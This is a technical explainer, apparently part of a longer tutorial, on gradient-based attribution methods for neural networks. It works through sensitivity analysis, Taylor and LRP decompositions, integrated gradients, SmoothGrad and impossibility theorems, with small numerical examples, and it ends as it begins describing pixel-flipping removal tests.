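With δ = 0.01, the example with the bias has ξ = (0.98, 3.99) and f(ξ) = 2.95. The scores are 0.04 and 0.01, which account for 0.05 of the output. The remaining 2.95 is f(ξ), which the method does not distribute. Because ξ is not a root, this Taylor decomposition does not explain the whole output. The 2015 paper accordingly treats only the relative sizes of sensitivity scores as meaningful.

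Increasing δ to 0.6 moves ξ to the nearest root and raises the scores to (2.4, 0.6) without changing their ratio. With that root, the two methods would agree on the ranking in this example and differ only in the total. They give opposite rankings when the root lies on the line to the origin, as it does in gradient times input. In a larger network, the path to the nearest root usually crosses many linear regions, so the squared derivatives at the root can differ from those at the input.

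### Searching for a suitable root

The 2015 paper illustrates a good root with a photograph of a building. The root is the same photograph with the building blurred, while the trees and the sky stay as they were. The difference between the two images contains only the building, so only its pixels can receive scores. This suggests looking for the closest input without the object:

minimise ‖ξ − x‖² subject to f(ξ) = 0, where ξ must be a valid input

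Solving this takes many evaluations of the network and may fail, because the problem is generally not convex. Even if the search finds a root point, that point may not help explain the decision, because small changes that a person would hardly notice, called adversarial perturbations, can alter a network's output drastically. The nearest root of the "building" score might be a photograph that still clearly contains a building, with a difference image that looks like noise. According to Sixt and Landgraf, the developers of Taylor methods gave such perturbations as one reason for not expanding the whole network directly.

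A smooth function that never goes below zero, such as a probability, has a minimum wherever it reaches zero, so its gradient at a root is zero and so are all the scores. The search therefore has to stop just before reaching a root. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Montavon and colleagues stopped at the nearest point where the output had fallen below a tenth of its original value. Their network had one hidden layer of 400 ReLU units and received two digits side by side. They trained it to output 100 if one of the digits was between 0 and 3, and 0 if neither was.

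Sensitivity analysis assigned considerable relevance to the border of the image, which contained no information. The heatmaps from the nearest root were more selective, but their scores left a large fraction of the output unexplained. Stopping the root search early accounts for at most a tenth of the output. The rest of the unexplained output must come from units that switched between the image and the reference point, as in the calculation for (7, 6).

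The choice of root can also make explanations jump. Kauffmann and colleagues studied models that detect anomalies, whose output grows as a data point moves away from normal examples. In the simplest case, the output is the distance to the closest normal example u:

f(x) = ‖x − u‖

The gradient of a distance has length 1, so the sensitivity scores add up to 1 whether the point is slightly or extremely unusual. The Taylor scores are (x_i − u_i)²/‖x − u‖ if u is the root and the derivative is taken just beside it, on the side of x. They add up to the distance and show which features make the point unusual. However, if x lies halfway between two normal examples, a tiny step can change which one is closest, so that two nearly identical points with nearly identical outputs get quite different explanations.

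### What the value zero stands for

Gradient times input avoids the search for a root point by always comparing the input with zero, so its scores depend on what zero means in the data. For example, a room temperature of 20 degrees Celsius is 293 kelvin. The derivative per degree is the same on both scales, but the score is almost 15 times as large in kelvin. In images where black pixels have the value 0, a black pixel always scores 0, even if the network uses it as evidence for a tyre. If white is 0 instead, the same pixel can get a large score.

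Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned this into a formal objection. Add a constant vector m to every input and subtract the effect of m in the biases of the first layer. If W is that layer's weight matrix and b its bias vector, the new bias is

b′ = b − W·m

The first layer's weighted sums are unchanged, since W(x + m) + b′ = Wx + b, and so are all later activations, the output and the gradient. But the score of feature i changes from x_i·g_i to (x_i + m_i)·g_i.

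Suppose someone measures x₂ in the running example from 4 upwards, so that x₂′ = x₂ − 4. The network without biases becomes

f(x₁, x₂′) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂′ + 4) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂′ − 4)

The input (1, 4) becomes (1, 0). Its output is still 6 and its gradient is still (2, 1), so the sensitivity scores remain (4, 1). Gradient times input changes from (2, 4) to (2, 0), so the ranking of the two features reverses and their scores no longer add up to the output.

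Kindermans and colleagues regard such a change as a sign of unreliability, because the two networks treat every image identically. A defender of the method can answer that the reference has changed, since zero used to mean x₂ = 0 and now means x₂ = 4 in the original measurements. An explicit root avoids the problem. The old root near (0, 0) becomes (0, −4) in the new measurements, so the difference x − x̃ is still (1, 4) and the scores are still (2, 4). With gradient times input, the preprocessing sets the reference, so a heatmap should come with a description of the preprocessing.

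For categories, zero may have no meaning. DNA models commonly encode each position as four numbers, one for each of the letters A, C, G and T, with 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. Gradient times input compares this with a position that has no letter. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a related ambiguity in the weights. Because exactly one of the four inputs is 1, adding a constant μ to the four weights that connect a position to a neuron and subtracting μ from the neuron's bias leaves the neuron's output unchanged for every valid sequence, but it changes the derivatives. A position whose letter makes no difference to the neuron could have four weights of 0 or, with a bias that is lower by 5, four weights of 5. Gradient times input would give the position a score of 0 in the first case and a large positive score in the second, although the neuron behaves the same way in both.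 The squared derivatives change too, so sensitivity analysis has the same problem, although it is unaffected by shifts of the input. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend subtracting the average of the four weights from each and adjusting the bias accordingly.

### The link to layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output without searching for a root of the whole network. It assigns the output value to the last neuron and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron distributes the relevance it has received among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed to its weighted sum. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) gives the simplest rule as

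R_i = Σ_j (x_i·w_ij / z_j) · R_j, with z_j = b_j + Σ_k x_k·w_kj

where x_i is the activation of a lower neuron, w_ij is its weight to the upper neuron j, and b_j is that neuron's bias.

In the running example without biases, the first hidden unit receives all the relevance, R = 6. Its weighted sum is also 6, of which x₁ contributes 2 and x₂ contributes 4. The rule therefore assigns relevance 2 to x₁ and 4 to x₂, the same as gradient times input.

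Shrikumar and colleagues showed why this happens in any network whose units are piecewise linear like the ReLU. When relevance passes back through two layers, the activation of a neuron between them appears once in the numerator, as an input to the next layer, and once in the denominator, as the weighted sum of the neuron's own inputs, so it cancels. After this has happened at every layer, the relevance of an input is its value times the gradient, which is the sum over all active paths to the output of the product of the weights along each path. A later paper on the same method, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), describes LRP and gradient times input as equivalent up to a scaling factor, provided that LRP does not use the extra terms that prevent division by numbers close to zero.

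Ancona and colleagues clarified that with other activation functions, the simple LRP rule still multiplies the input by a kind of gradient, but replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to the weighted sum it receives. For an active ReLU, both are 1. For tanh at a weighted sum of 2, the slope is about 0.07 and the ratio is about 0.48, so LRP passes back much more than the gradient does.

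Biases also matter here. With the bias of −3, the first unit's relevance and weighted sum are both 3. The rule gives x₁ a score of (2/3)·3 = 2 and x₂ a score of (4/3)·3 = 4, the same as gradient times input. The bias receives (−3/3)·3 = −3. The three shares add up to the output of 3, so relevance is conserved only if the bias's share is included. Leaving the bias out of the denominator changes the feature scores to (2/6)·3 = 1 and (4/6)·3 = 2, which are the scores for the root (0.5, 2) on the line from the input to the origin.

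### Deep Taylor decomposition and its critics

Deep Taylor decomposition was the reply of Montavon and colleagues to the difficulty of finding one root for a whole network. They apply a separate Taylor expansion to each neuron, starting at the output and working back. A single ReLU neuron is linear while it is active, so its roots are easy to calculate. The result is again a set of LRP rules, each with its own way of choosing the root:

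- The w² rule chooses the nearest root and distributes a neuron's relevance in proportion to the squared weights.
- The z⁺ rule is for inputs that cannot be negative. It shrinks the inputs with positive weights together and distributes relevance in proportion to x_i·w_ij, counting only positive weights.
- The zᴮ rule is for inputs with a lower and an upper limit, such as pixels.

In the example with the bias, the w² rule gives (2.4, 0.6) and the z⁺ rule gives (1, 2), so choosing a rule has replaced choosing a root. The 2015 paper bases this choice on the range of valid inputs, which does rule out some roots. If the features are pixel intensities, for example, the nearest root (−0.2, 3.4) isn't a possible input. But (0, 3) and (0.5, 2) remain, and they give different rankings of the features.

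For networks with one hidden layer and no positive biases, the paper proves that these rules conserve the output and never produce negative scores. In the experiment with pairs of digits, the deep Taylor scores added up to the output as predicted. This confirms the calculation but isn't evidence that the scores are better explanations, because the rules guarantee this sum. Deeper networks also need an approximation, because the relevance of a hidden neuron depends on everything above it. The usual approximation treats the relevance as the neuron's activation multiplied by a positive constant.

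Sixt and Landgraf argue that the theory does not justify the resulting rules. They prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge the area in which a root is valid. The root must still lie in the same linear region as the neuron's actual input, where the regions are defined by all the layers above. The rules do not enforce this. Sixt and Landgraf tested them on a network with three layers of ten units and random weights, using 1,000 random inputs. With the widely used gamma rule, only 38.7 per cent of the root points had the same gradient as the input. Points in the same region always have equal gradients, but points in different regions sometimes do too, so the share of roots in the correct region may be lower. The test shows that the rules can violate the condition, but not how often they do so in trained networks.

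Their other results concern how the roots vary with the input. If each root stays fixed when the input changes slightly, the method reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and its root, which is gradient times input if the root is zero. If the root moves with the input, the root's derivative also enters the calculation, because each layer differentiates the relevance computed for the layer above. The theory puts almost no restriction on how the root may move, so a suitable choice can produce any explanation. This undermines the theory as a justification for a particular rule. The rule could still give useful heatmaps, but tests would have to show that.

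In one such test, Sixt and Landgraf trained a network to answer questions about pictures of simple objects, such as cubes and spheres, with 93 per cent accuracy. The z⁺ rule highlighted the object that the question was about. When they used the rule to explain a wrong answer instead of the correct one, the heatmaps looked the same. The heatmaps therefore showed which object was relevant to the question, but could not explain why the network preferred one answer to another.

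### Why conservation fails in transformers

Gradient times input does not conserve a transformer's output, even when the biases are removed. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) identifies attention and layer normalisation as the two components that break conservation. They break it because their outputs don't scale in proportion to their inputs.

An attention head computes a new vector for each token as a weighted average of the tokens' vectors x_i:

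y_j = Σ_i p_ij·x_i

The weights p_ij come from a softmax over matching scores q_ij, which measure how well token i fits the query, the vector of the token that is collecting information. If all the vectors double, the matching scores quadruple, since each is a product of two vectors. The weights shift towards the best match, so the average does not simply double. Differentiating with respect to the common scale gives the equation that Ali and colleagues report:

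Σ_i R(x_i) + Σ_j R(x′_j) = Σ_j R(y_j) + 2 Σ_j Cov_j(q, x)·∂f/∂y_j

Here x′_j is the query vector and Cov_j is the covariance between matching scores and token vectors under the weights p_ij. Conservation requires the last term to be zero, which is unlikely because the matching scores are computed from the same vectors.

An example with scalars instead of vectors shows the size of the effect. Suppose the two tokens have values 1 and 0, and the query is 1. The matching scores are 1 and 0, the attention weights are 0.731 and 0.269, and the output is 0.731. Gradient times input gives 0.928 to the first token, 0 to the second and 0.197 to the query. The total is 1.124, more than 1.5 times the output.

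Layer normalisation has the opposite effect. It subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling the activations doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the result stays the same. This is the scaling rule with k = 0, and the scores in front of the layer therefore add up to zero, whatever total arrived from above. In practice, the layer adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and Ali and colleagues derive

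Σ_i R(x_i) = (1 − Var[x] / (ε + Var[x])) · Σ_i R(y_i)

With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 of the total remains. Individual scores can still be large, but the positive and negative ones cancel. If a model first normalises each token's embedding, the sum of gradient times input over the embedding is almost zero for every token, even for tokens that strongly affect the output. Residual connections, which carry activations around a layer, can preserve some of the total elsewhere in the network.

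To restore conservation, Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants in the backward pass. Programmers can do this by "detaching" them, so that no gradient flows through them. Attention and layer normalization then become linear, and ordinary gradient times input on the modified computation gives conservative LRP rules for them. This adds no computation, since the backward pass has less to calculate. Ali and colleagues tested the method on text, images and molecules by adding or removing features according to their scores, and report that it beat existing methods in most of the tests.

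In the two-token example, fixing the attention weights gives scores of 0.731 for the first token and 0 for the second, which add up to the output. The query also scores 0, even though changing it would change the attention weights and therefore the output. The modified scores divide the output among the tokens that supplied its content, but they don't show why the model attended to those tokens. A word that matters only because it directs attention to another word scores 0.

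## What mathematical analysis shows about the shared assumptions

Sensitivity analysis and simple Taylor decomposition both build their scores from derivatives taken at a single point. Anyone who uses the scores to explain a decision relies on three assumptions:

- The gradient at that point represents the function over the whole change of interest, for example from a blank image to the actual one.
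- The features act additively, so changing several of them has the sum of their separate effects.
- The chosen output is the right quantity to explain.

Each assumption can fail even if backpropagation computes every derivative correctly. Small functions show how, because one can check the scores by hand.

### Saturation

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, uses a network with one input and one ReLU unit:

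f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the function is saturated, meaning that small changes in x no longer change the output. The gradient there is 0, so the sensitivity score and gradient times input are both 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The paper proposes an axiom to rule out such scores. If an input and a reference differ in a single feature and have different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score.

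Expanding around an explicit root doesn't give the right total either. The only root is x = 0, where the slope is 1, so the Taylor score is 1·(2 − 0) = 2. This is twice the output, because the expansion keeps rising after x = 1, where the function becomes flat.

Saturation can also hide redundant features. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

at (1, 1), where the output is 1. Either feature would be enough to produce it, as when a network recognises a car from either of two visible wheels. Both derivatives are 0. Setting one feature to zero doesn't change the output either, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. Removing features one at a time therefore misses the same thing as the gradient.

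A score of 0 at x = 2 is reasonable for sensitivity analysis, because a slight change to x there has no effect. This argument does not justify gradient times input. It also depends on how small the changes are in practice. A pixel stored in 8 bits cannot change by less than 1/255 of its range, and the network is not guaranteed to stay linear over that distance.

### Integrated gradients as a reply to saturation

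Integrated gradients averages the derivative along a straight line from a reference x′ to the input instead of relying on one point:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with reference 0 and input 2, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line between them and 0 on the second. The average derivative is ½, so the score is 2·½ = 1, which equals the output. In the example with two redundant features, each feature gets a score of ½.

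The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). This property, called completeness, is conservation measured from the reference x′. The proof requires f to be differentiable almost everywhere along the line from x′ to x, a condition that can fail if the line runs along a kink in f.

If f(tx) = tᵏ·f(x), integrated gradients with zero as the reference equals gradient times input divided by k. This is because the gradient at αx is αᵏ⁻¹ times the gradient at x, and the average of αᵏ⁻¹ between 0 and 1 is 1/k. In a ReLU network without biases, k is 1, so the two methods give identical scores. The extra computation in integrated gradients is only useful where something breaks the scaling property, as the two constants do in the saturation example.

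In practice, programs approximate the integral by averaging over a limited number of points, so saturation can still distort the score. Suppose the input to f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is 100, so the function rises only on the first hundredth of the path from 0. The correct score is 1. With 20 evenly spaced points from 5 to 100, every derivative is 0, so the score is 0. With 20 points from 0 to 95, one derivative is 1, so the score is 100/20 = 5. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) examines whether the steep parts of the path dominate the score and what the gradients in the flat parts contribute.

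Integrated gradients was introduced as the only method that satisfies certain axioms, but later papers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives four different sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods. These proofs are a reason to use the method only for someone who needs scores with those properties.

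### Interactions

Multiplication is the simplest case in which features do not act additively. For the product x₁x₂, the gradient-times-input scores always add up to twice the output. At (2, 3), the output is 6 and the gradient is (3, 2), so both scores are 6. Each score correctly gives the drop in output when that input alone is set to zero, but adding them counts the same 6 twice.

Integrated gradients from (0, 0) again splits the output equally, into (3, 3), although no removal changes the output by 3. For products of powers, the method divides the output in proportion to the exponents. For example, x₁²x₂ has the value 12 at (2, 3), and x₁ gets 8 while x₂ gets 4. Gradient times input gives them 24 and 12, three times as much. Dividing in proportion to the exponents is reasonable, but it is a convention, because the features produce the output jointly.

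For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the partial derivatives are 3 and 2, so sensitivity analysis assigns the features their squares, 9 and 4. These scores correctly describe changes to one feature at a time. Using the gradient to predict a joint change also assumes that the features' effects add. If both features rise by 1, the gradient predicts an increase of 3 + 2 = 5, but the output rises by 6, from 6 to 12. The missing 1 is the product of the two changes. At (0, 0) both derivatives are zero, so the heatmap is blank, although raising both features to 1 would raise the output to 1.

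ReLU networks contain no such products, and inside one linear region their features act additively. The features interact because units switch on or off. In the example with the redundant features, whether x₁ matters depends on how large x₂ is, because x₂ can switch the unit off by itself.

### Explanations that jump

Montavon and colleagues list continuity among the properties of a good explanation: two nearly equivalent inputs should get nearly equivalent explanations, provided that the function itself is continuous. They measure violations by the largest value of

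‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

over all pairs of inputs, that is, by how far the scores move in relation to the inputs. Their example is max(x₁, x₂) for inputs that are not negative. A ReLU network can compute it as

f(x) = ReLU(0.5·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5·ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + 0.5·ReLU(x₁ + x₂))

The output is 3.01 at both (3.01, 3) and (3, 3.01), but the explanations are opposite:

| Input | Output | Sensitivity analysis | Gradient times input |
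|---|---|---|---|
| (3.01, 3) | 3.01 | (1, 0) | (3.01, 0) |
| (3, 3.01) | 3.01 | (0, 1) | (0, 3.01) |

The two inputs are about 0.014 apart, so the ratio is about 141 for sensitivity analysis and 426 for gradient times input. Both ratios grow without limit as the points approach the line x₁ = x₂. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) has the same problem, because this network has no biases and the method gives the same scores as gradient times input. But deep Taylor decomposition produces a smooth transition between the two explanations.

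Whether the jump is a fault depends on the question the explanation is meant to answer. Someone who wants to raise max(x₁, x₂) slightly should increase whichever feature is larger, so the correct advice switches at the line. A smooth explanation would recommend increasing both a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a related proof by Fokkema and colleagues that attribution methods with continuous scores can give wrong advice near a decision boundary, where the direction of the best change should switch. The jump is harder to defend when the goal is to divide the output value between the features. It seems unreasonable to give a feature with the value 3 no credit when the other is 3.01 and all the credit when the other is 2.99.

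### Shattered gradients

A real network has a great many linear regions, so its gradient may change many times over a short distance. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how similar the gradients at different inputs are before training, when the weights are random.

They started with networks that had one input, one output and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

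A gradient is a sum over the active paths through the network, and each path contributes the product of its weights. When the weights are random, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs can correlate only through paths that are active for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half the units in a layer and that a quarter of the units are active for both inputs, so half the units active for one input are also active for the other. A path through L layers is active for both inputs only if its unit in every layer is, so the correlation is (½)ᴸ.

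Residual networks have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged. A path that takes the skip connection cannot be switched off at that layer, so the correlation shrinks more slowly. It shrinks more slowly still with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values over a batch of inputs, and a factor β that multiplies the output of each layer before it joins the skip connection:

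| Network | Correlation of gradients | L = 10 | L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | (½)ᴸ | 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Skip connections | (¾)ᴸ | 0.06 | 6·10⁻⁷ |
| Skip connections, batch normalisation, β = 1 | roughly 1/√L | 0.3 | 0.14 |

Smaller values of β preserve more of the correlation. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.1 with β = 1 and 0.7 with β = 0.1. They also measured gradients in untrained image networks with 2 to 50 layers, using small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. With 2 layers, the gradients of different photographs showed visible similarities. At 50 layers, these similarities remained only in networks with skip connections.

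The analysis makes noisy heatmaps plausible, but it doesn't predict how noisy the heatmap of a trained network will be. Balduzzi and colleagues state that it applies only at initialisation and that shattering should decrease during training. The formulas also describe pairs of inputs that share only half of their active units in each layer. Two almost identical photographs may share nearly all of them, so their gradients can be much more alike.

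### SmoothGrad as a reply to noise

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show with a sine wave how a gradient can be noisy while the function hardly fluctuates. They add a wave with a small height and a high frequency to the training loss. The same construction works for any output, for example:

f(x) = x + 0.001·sin(10,000·x)

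The function f(x) = x + 0.001·sin(10,000·x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its derivative, 1 + 10·cos(10,000·x), ranges from −9 to 11. The derivative at a single point is therefore almost useless for predicting the effect of raising x by 0.1.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

SG_i(x) = (1/n) · Σ_k ∂f/∂x_i(x + ε_k), with each ε_k drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

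In the example, with σ = 0.1, the cosine averages out and the expected result is 1, but some noise remains when the number of copies is limited. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses about 50 copies, with noise of 5 to 20 per cent of the input's range. The derivative in the example typically fluctuates by about 7, and averaging 50 independent copies reduces this by a factor of about 7. The average would still be off by about 1, which is as large as the value it is meant to estimate.

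Sensitivity scores depend on whether the derivatives are averaged or squared first. Averaging first gives a value near 1 if there are enough copies. Squaring first gives an average of 51, nearly all of it noise, because squares are never negative and so cannot cancel.

In expectation, the average gradient equals the gradient of a blurred function whose value at x is the average output over the noisy copies. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) accordingly describes SmoothGrad as slightly less local than the plain gradient. Blurring softens the jump in the gradient of max(x₁, x₂). With σ = 0.1, the scores at (3.01, 3) are about (0.53, 0.47) instead of (1, 0), and they change gradually as the input crosses the line. Blurring does little about saturation unless the noise reaches the sloping part of the function. At x = 2 in the saturation example, noise with σ = 0.1 practically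 never takes the input below 1, so the score stays at 0.

Researchers have not settled whether the fluctuations are an error. The original *SmoothGrad* paper conjectures that noisy gradients cause noisy heatmaps, but allows that the averaging may work for another reason, such as the noise affecting some image textures more than others. Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* leaves open whether the noise reflects real features of the learned model or the limits of the method. If the network's function really fluctuates, smoothing makes the map more readable by hiding the fluctuations.

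### A change to the logits that no probability reveals

The assumption about the output can fail even in a linear model. If one adds the same function g(x) to every logit, the factor exp(g(x)) appears in the numerator of the softmax and in every term of its denominator, and cancels:

exp(S_c + g) / Σ_k exp(S_k + g) = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Adding the same function g of the input to every logit of a softmax classifier leaves its predictions and confidence unchanged for every input. But it also adds the gradient of g to the gradient of each logit, and g can be any differentiable function. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the gradient of an individual logit is meaningless on its own.

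Suppose a network has two classes with S_boat = 2x₁ and S_car = x₂, and add g = −2x₁ + 5x₂ to both. At (1, 1):

| | Original network | After adding g |
|---|---|---|
| Boat logit | 2 | 5 |
| Car logit | 1 | 4 |
| Probability of boat | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gradient of boat logit | (2, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Sensitivity scores | (4, 0) | (0, 25) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Gradient of boat logit minus car logit | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |

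Only x₁ appears to matter for "boat" in the original network, and only x₂ appears to matter after the change. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) made this kind of change to VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. Heatmaps computed from the logits then highlighted the upper left corner regardless of the class, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities stayed the same. These heatmaps were computed at the last convolutional layer rather than at the pixels, but the same algebra applies.

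Developers do not normally add such a function on purpose, but the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine g. It is therefore unclear why the logit gradients of ordinary networks look meaningful at all. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the logits also contain information about what the images of a class look like. If one treats exp(S_c(x)) as proportional to the probability density of images x in class c, the gradient of the logit is the gradient of the log-density. For the boat class, it then shows which changes would make the picture more typical of boats, which may differ from what separates boats from cars for this network.

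To test this idea, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training term that brought the implied density closer to the real images, a second had a term that did the opposite, and a third penalised long gradients. They then set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy remained. The first and third versions kept the most accuracy, and the second kept the least. They also used the gradients of all the versions to select pixels for the same standard network. More surprisingly, the gradients from the first and third versions identified that network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did.

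A heatmap can therefore do well in this test by reflecting the general structure of photographs, even if it doesn't come from the network whose decision it is supposed to explain. The experiment supports the density explanation but doesn't establish it, and Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training would bring the density close to the data. They advise against using logit gradients to interpret a classifier.

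Switching to probabilities removes g but brings back saturation. When a network is very confident, its gradients are near zero and small disturbances can dominate them. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the performance of gradient-based methods varied considerably between logits and probabilities, and that logits located the relevant region better. Using the difference between two logits avoids both problems, because g cancels and the softmax plays no part. However, this difference explains something narrower, such as why the network favors boat over car. For language models, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference between the logits of two possible next tokens as the output that its gradient-based comparison methods explain.

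### The impossibility theorems

The examples so far concern particular functions. Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether a user who sees only the scores can reliably infer how a model would behave if a feature changed. They had two practical tasks in mind. One is recourse, or advising a person how to change an outcome, for instance by telling a loan applicant whether a higher credit score would help. The other is finding spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that should not affect the diagnosis.

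They treat the inference as a test between two hypotheses about the function near x, for example that it rises with feature j or that it falls. The user applies some rule to the scores and decides. Let a be the probability with which the rule is guaranteed to accept the first hypothesis whenever it is true, and b the probability with which it is guaranteed to reject it whenever the second is true. Both guarantees must hold for every model under consideration. Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin achieves a + b = 1. The main theorem states that the scores allow nothing better:

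a + b ≤ 1

It holds under these conditions:

- The attribution method is complete, so the scores add up to f(x) minus the (average) output at the reference.
- The method is linear in a limited sense. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), the score of each feature depends only on its own function.
- At least part of the reference lies outside the neighbourhood of x that the user is asking about.
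- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near x with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Sufficiently large ReLU networks satisfy this, but linear models do not.

In their proof, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model for any combination of behaviour near x and desired score. A simple example has one feature, with input x = 1 and reference 0, and two functions, f(x) = x and g(x) = min(3x, 2 − x). Both functions equal 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But g peaks at 1.5 when x = 0.5 and then falls, so raising x from 1 would increase f and decrease g. A positive score therefore does not mean that raising the feature raises the output.

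The theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over all subsets of the other features. It doesn't cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs at inputs near x), because none of these is complete. The result is separate from *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which concerns the ranking of strongly correlated features.

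### Where gradients and Taylor scores stand

Neither squared gradients nor gradient times input is complete in general. In the saturation example, both scores are 0 while the output differs from the reference output by 1. Gradient times input does become complete for ReLU networks without biases if the reference is zero. But these networks must obey f(tx) = t·f(x), so they are not a rich enough class for the theorem. Both methods therefore fall outside it, though they have simpler weaknesses, which the same two functions at x = 1 help to show:

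| Method | f = x | f = min(3x, 2 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | −1 |
| Taylor decomposition with a root in the same linear region | 1 (root at 0) | 1 (root at 2) |
| Integrated gradients from 0 | 1 | 1 |

Sensitivity analysis squares the derivative, so it cannot show whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Taylor decomposition with an explicit root cannot show this either, even though its root can vary with the model. It fails for the same reason the theorem holds, which is that a conserving method must assign the whole output to a feature that alone accounts for it. Gradient times input does distinguish the two functions here, because the user knows x and can divide the score by the feature's value to recover the derivative. This is impossible if the value is 0, as for a black pixel.

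Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a positive result for the plain gradient. For a small enough change in a feature, it perfectly separates models that barely respond from models that respond clearly, whereas complete and linear methods still do no better than guessing. This formalises the defence that a gradient is correct about infinitesimal change. The result is worded as if one distance would work for a whole class of models, but the proof picks the distance for a given model, so the guarantee holds for each model at some distance that the user does not know. No fixed distance works for all ReLU networks, because a network can have a gradient of zero at the input and stay flat for the first half of that distance, then become steep in the second.

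The main theorem has a limitation of its own, since it demands success on every model in the class, including contrived ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also considered averages. For the functions f(x) = a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a normal distribution, they calculate that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the derivative between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. (The calculation assumes that the reference values average zero, which the proposition does not mention.)

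Bilodeau and colleagues then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and selected 20 examples. To find the networks' true behaviour, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction. SHAP and integrated gradients were almost always close to random guessing at predicting the direction of change and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the tabular networks are simpler, so a gradient stays accurate over a longer distance. The image results are also a warning for sensitivity analysis, because the gradient failed to predict the effect of even a modest change of 10 per cent in one pixel.

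They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, which can take many evaluations. They calculate that checking whether a network responds to a 10-pixel watermark would take about 20,000 evaluations, with no false alarms and a more than 90 per cent chance of detecting a real response. The calculation assumes a limit on how steep the function can be, and it defines a response as an output change of more than 1 per cent when the pixels change by 5 per cent. Computing a gradient takes one backward pass but does not provide these guarantees.

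*Matryoshka Attribution* is a recent response to the theorem, in which Arora and colleagues train the scores directly. At each step they keep a randomly chosen number of the highest-scoring components of a language model, replace the others with their values from a different input, and adjust the scores to preserve the original output. They argue that the theorem does not apply, because only the order of the scores matters and because the method directly optimises a user-defined task, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended. The second argument is stronger, as Arora and colleagues say, but it limits what the scores can be used for. Scores trained to show which components preserve an answer need not show what a small change to one of them would do. The method also still uses gradients. Arora and colleagues prove that the first training step uses a centred form of gradient times input, calculated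 while some components are partly replaced, and that a single step of simple gradient descent gives, on average, a centred form of integrated gradients.

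## Removal tests: deleting the features ranked highest

Bilodeau and colleagues advise changing the input and looking at the output to learn how a network behaves. A removal test does this by deleting the features with the highest relevance scores first. It tests what Montavon and colleagues call selectivity, which means that relevance should go to the features with the strongest effect on the output.

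### Pixel-flipping

The version for images has the name pixel-flipping, and it works like this:

1. Compute the relevance scores for one input and rank the features.
2. Record the output.
3. Remove the feature with the highest score, for example by setting a pixel to black.
4. Run the network on the altered input and record the output again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no features are left.
6. Plot the recorded outputs against the share of features removed, and compute the area under the curve.

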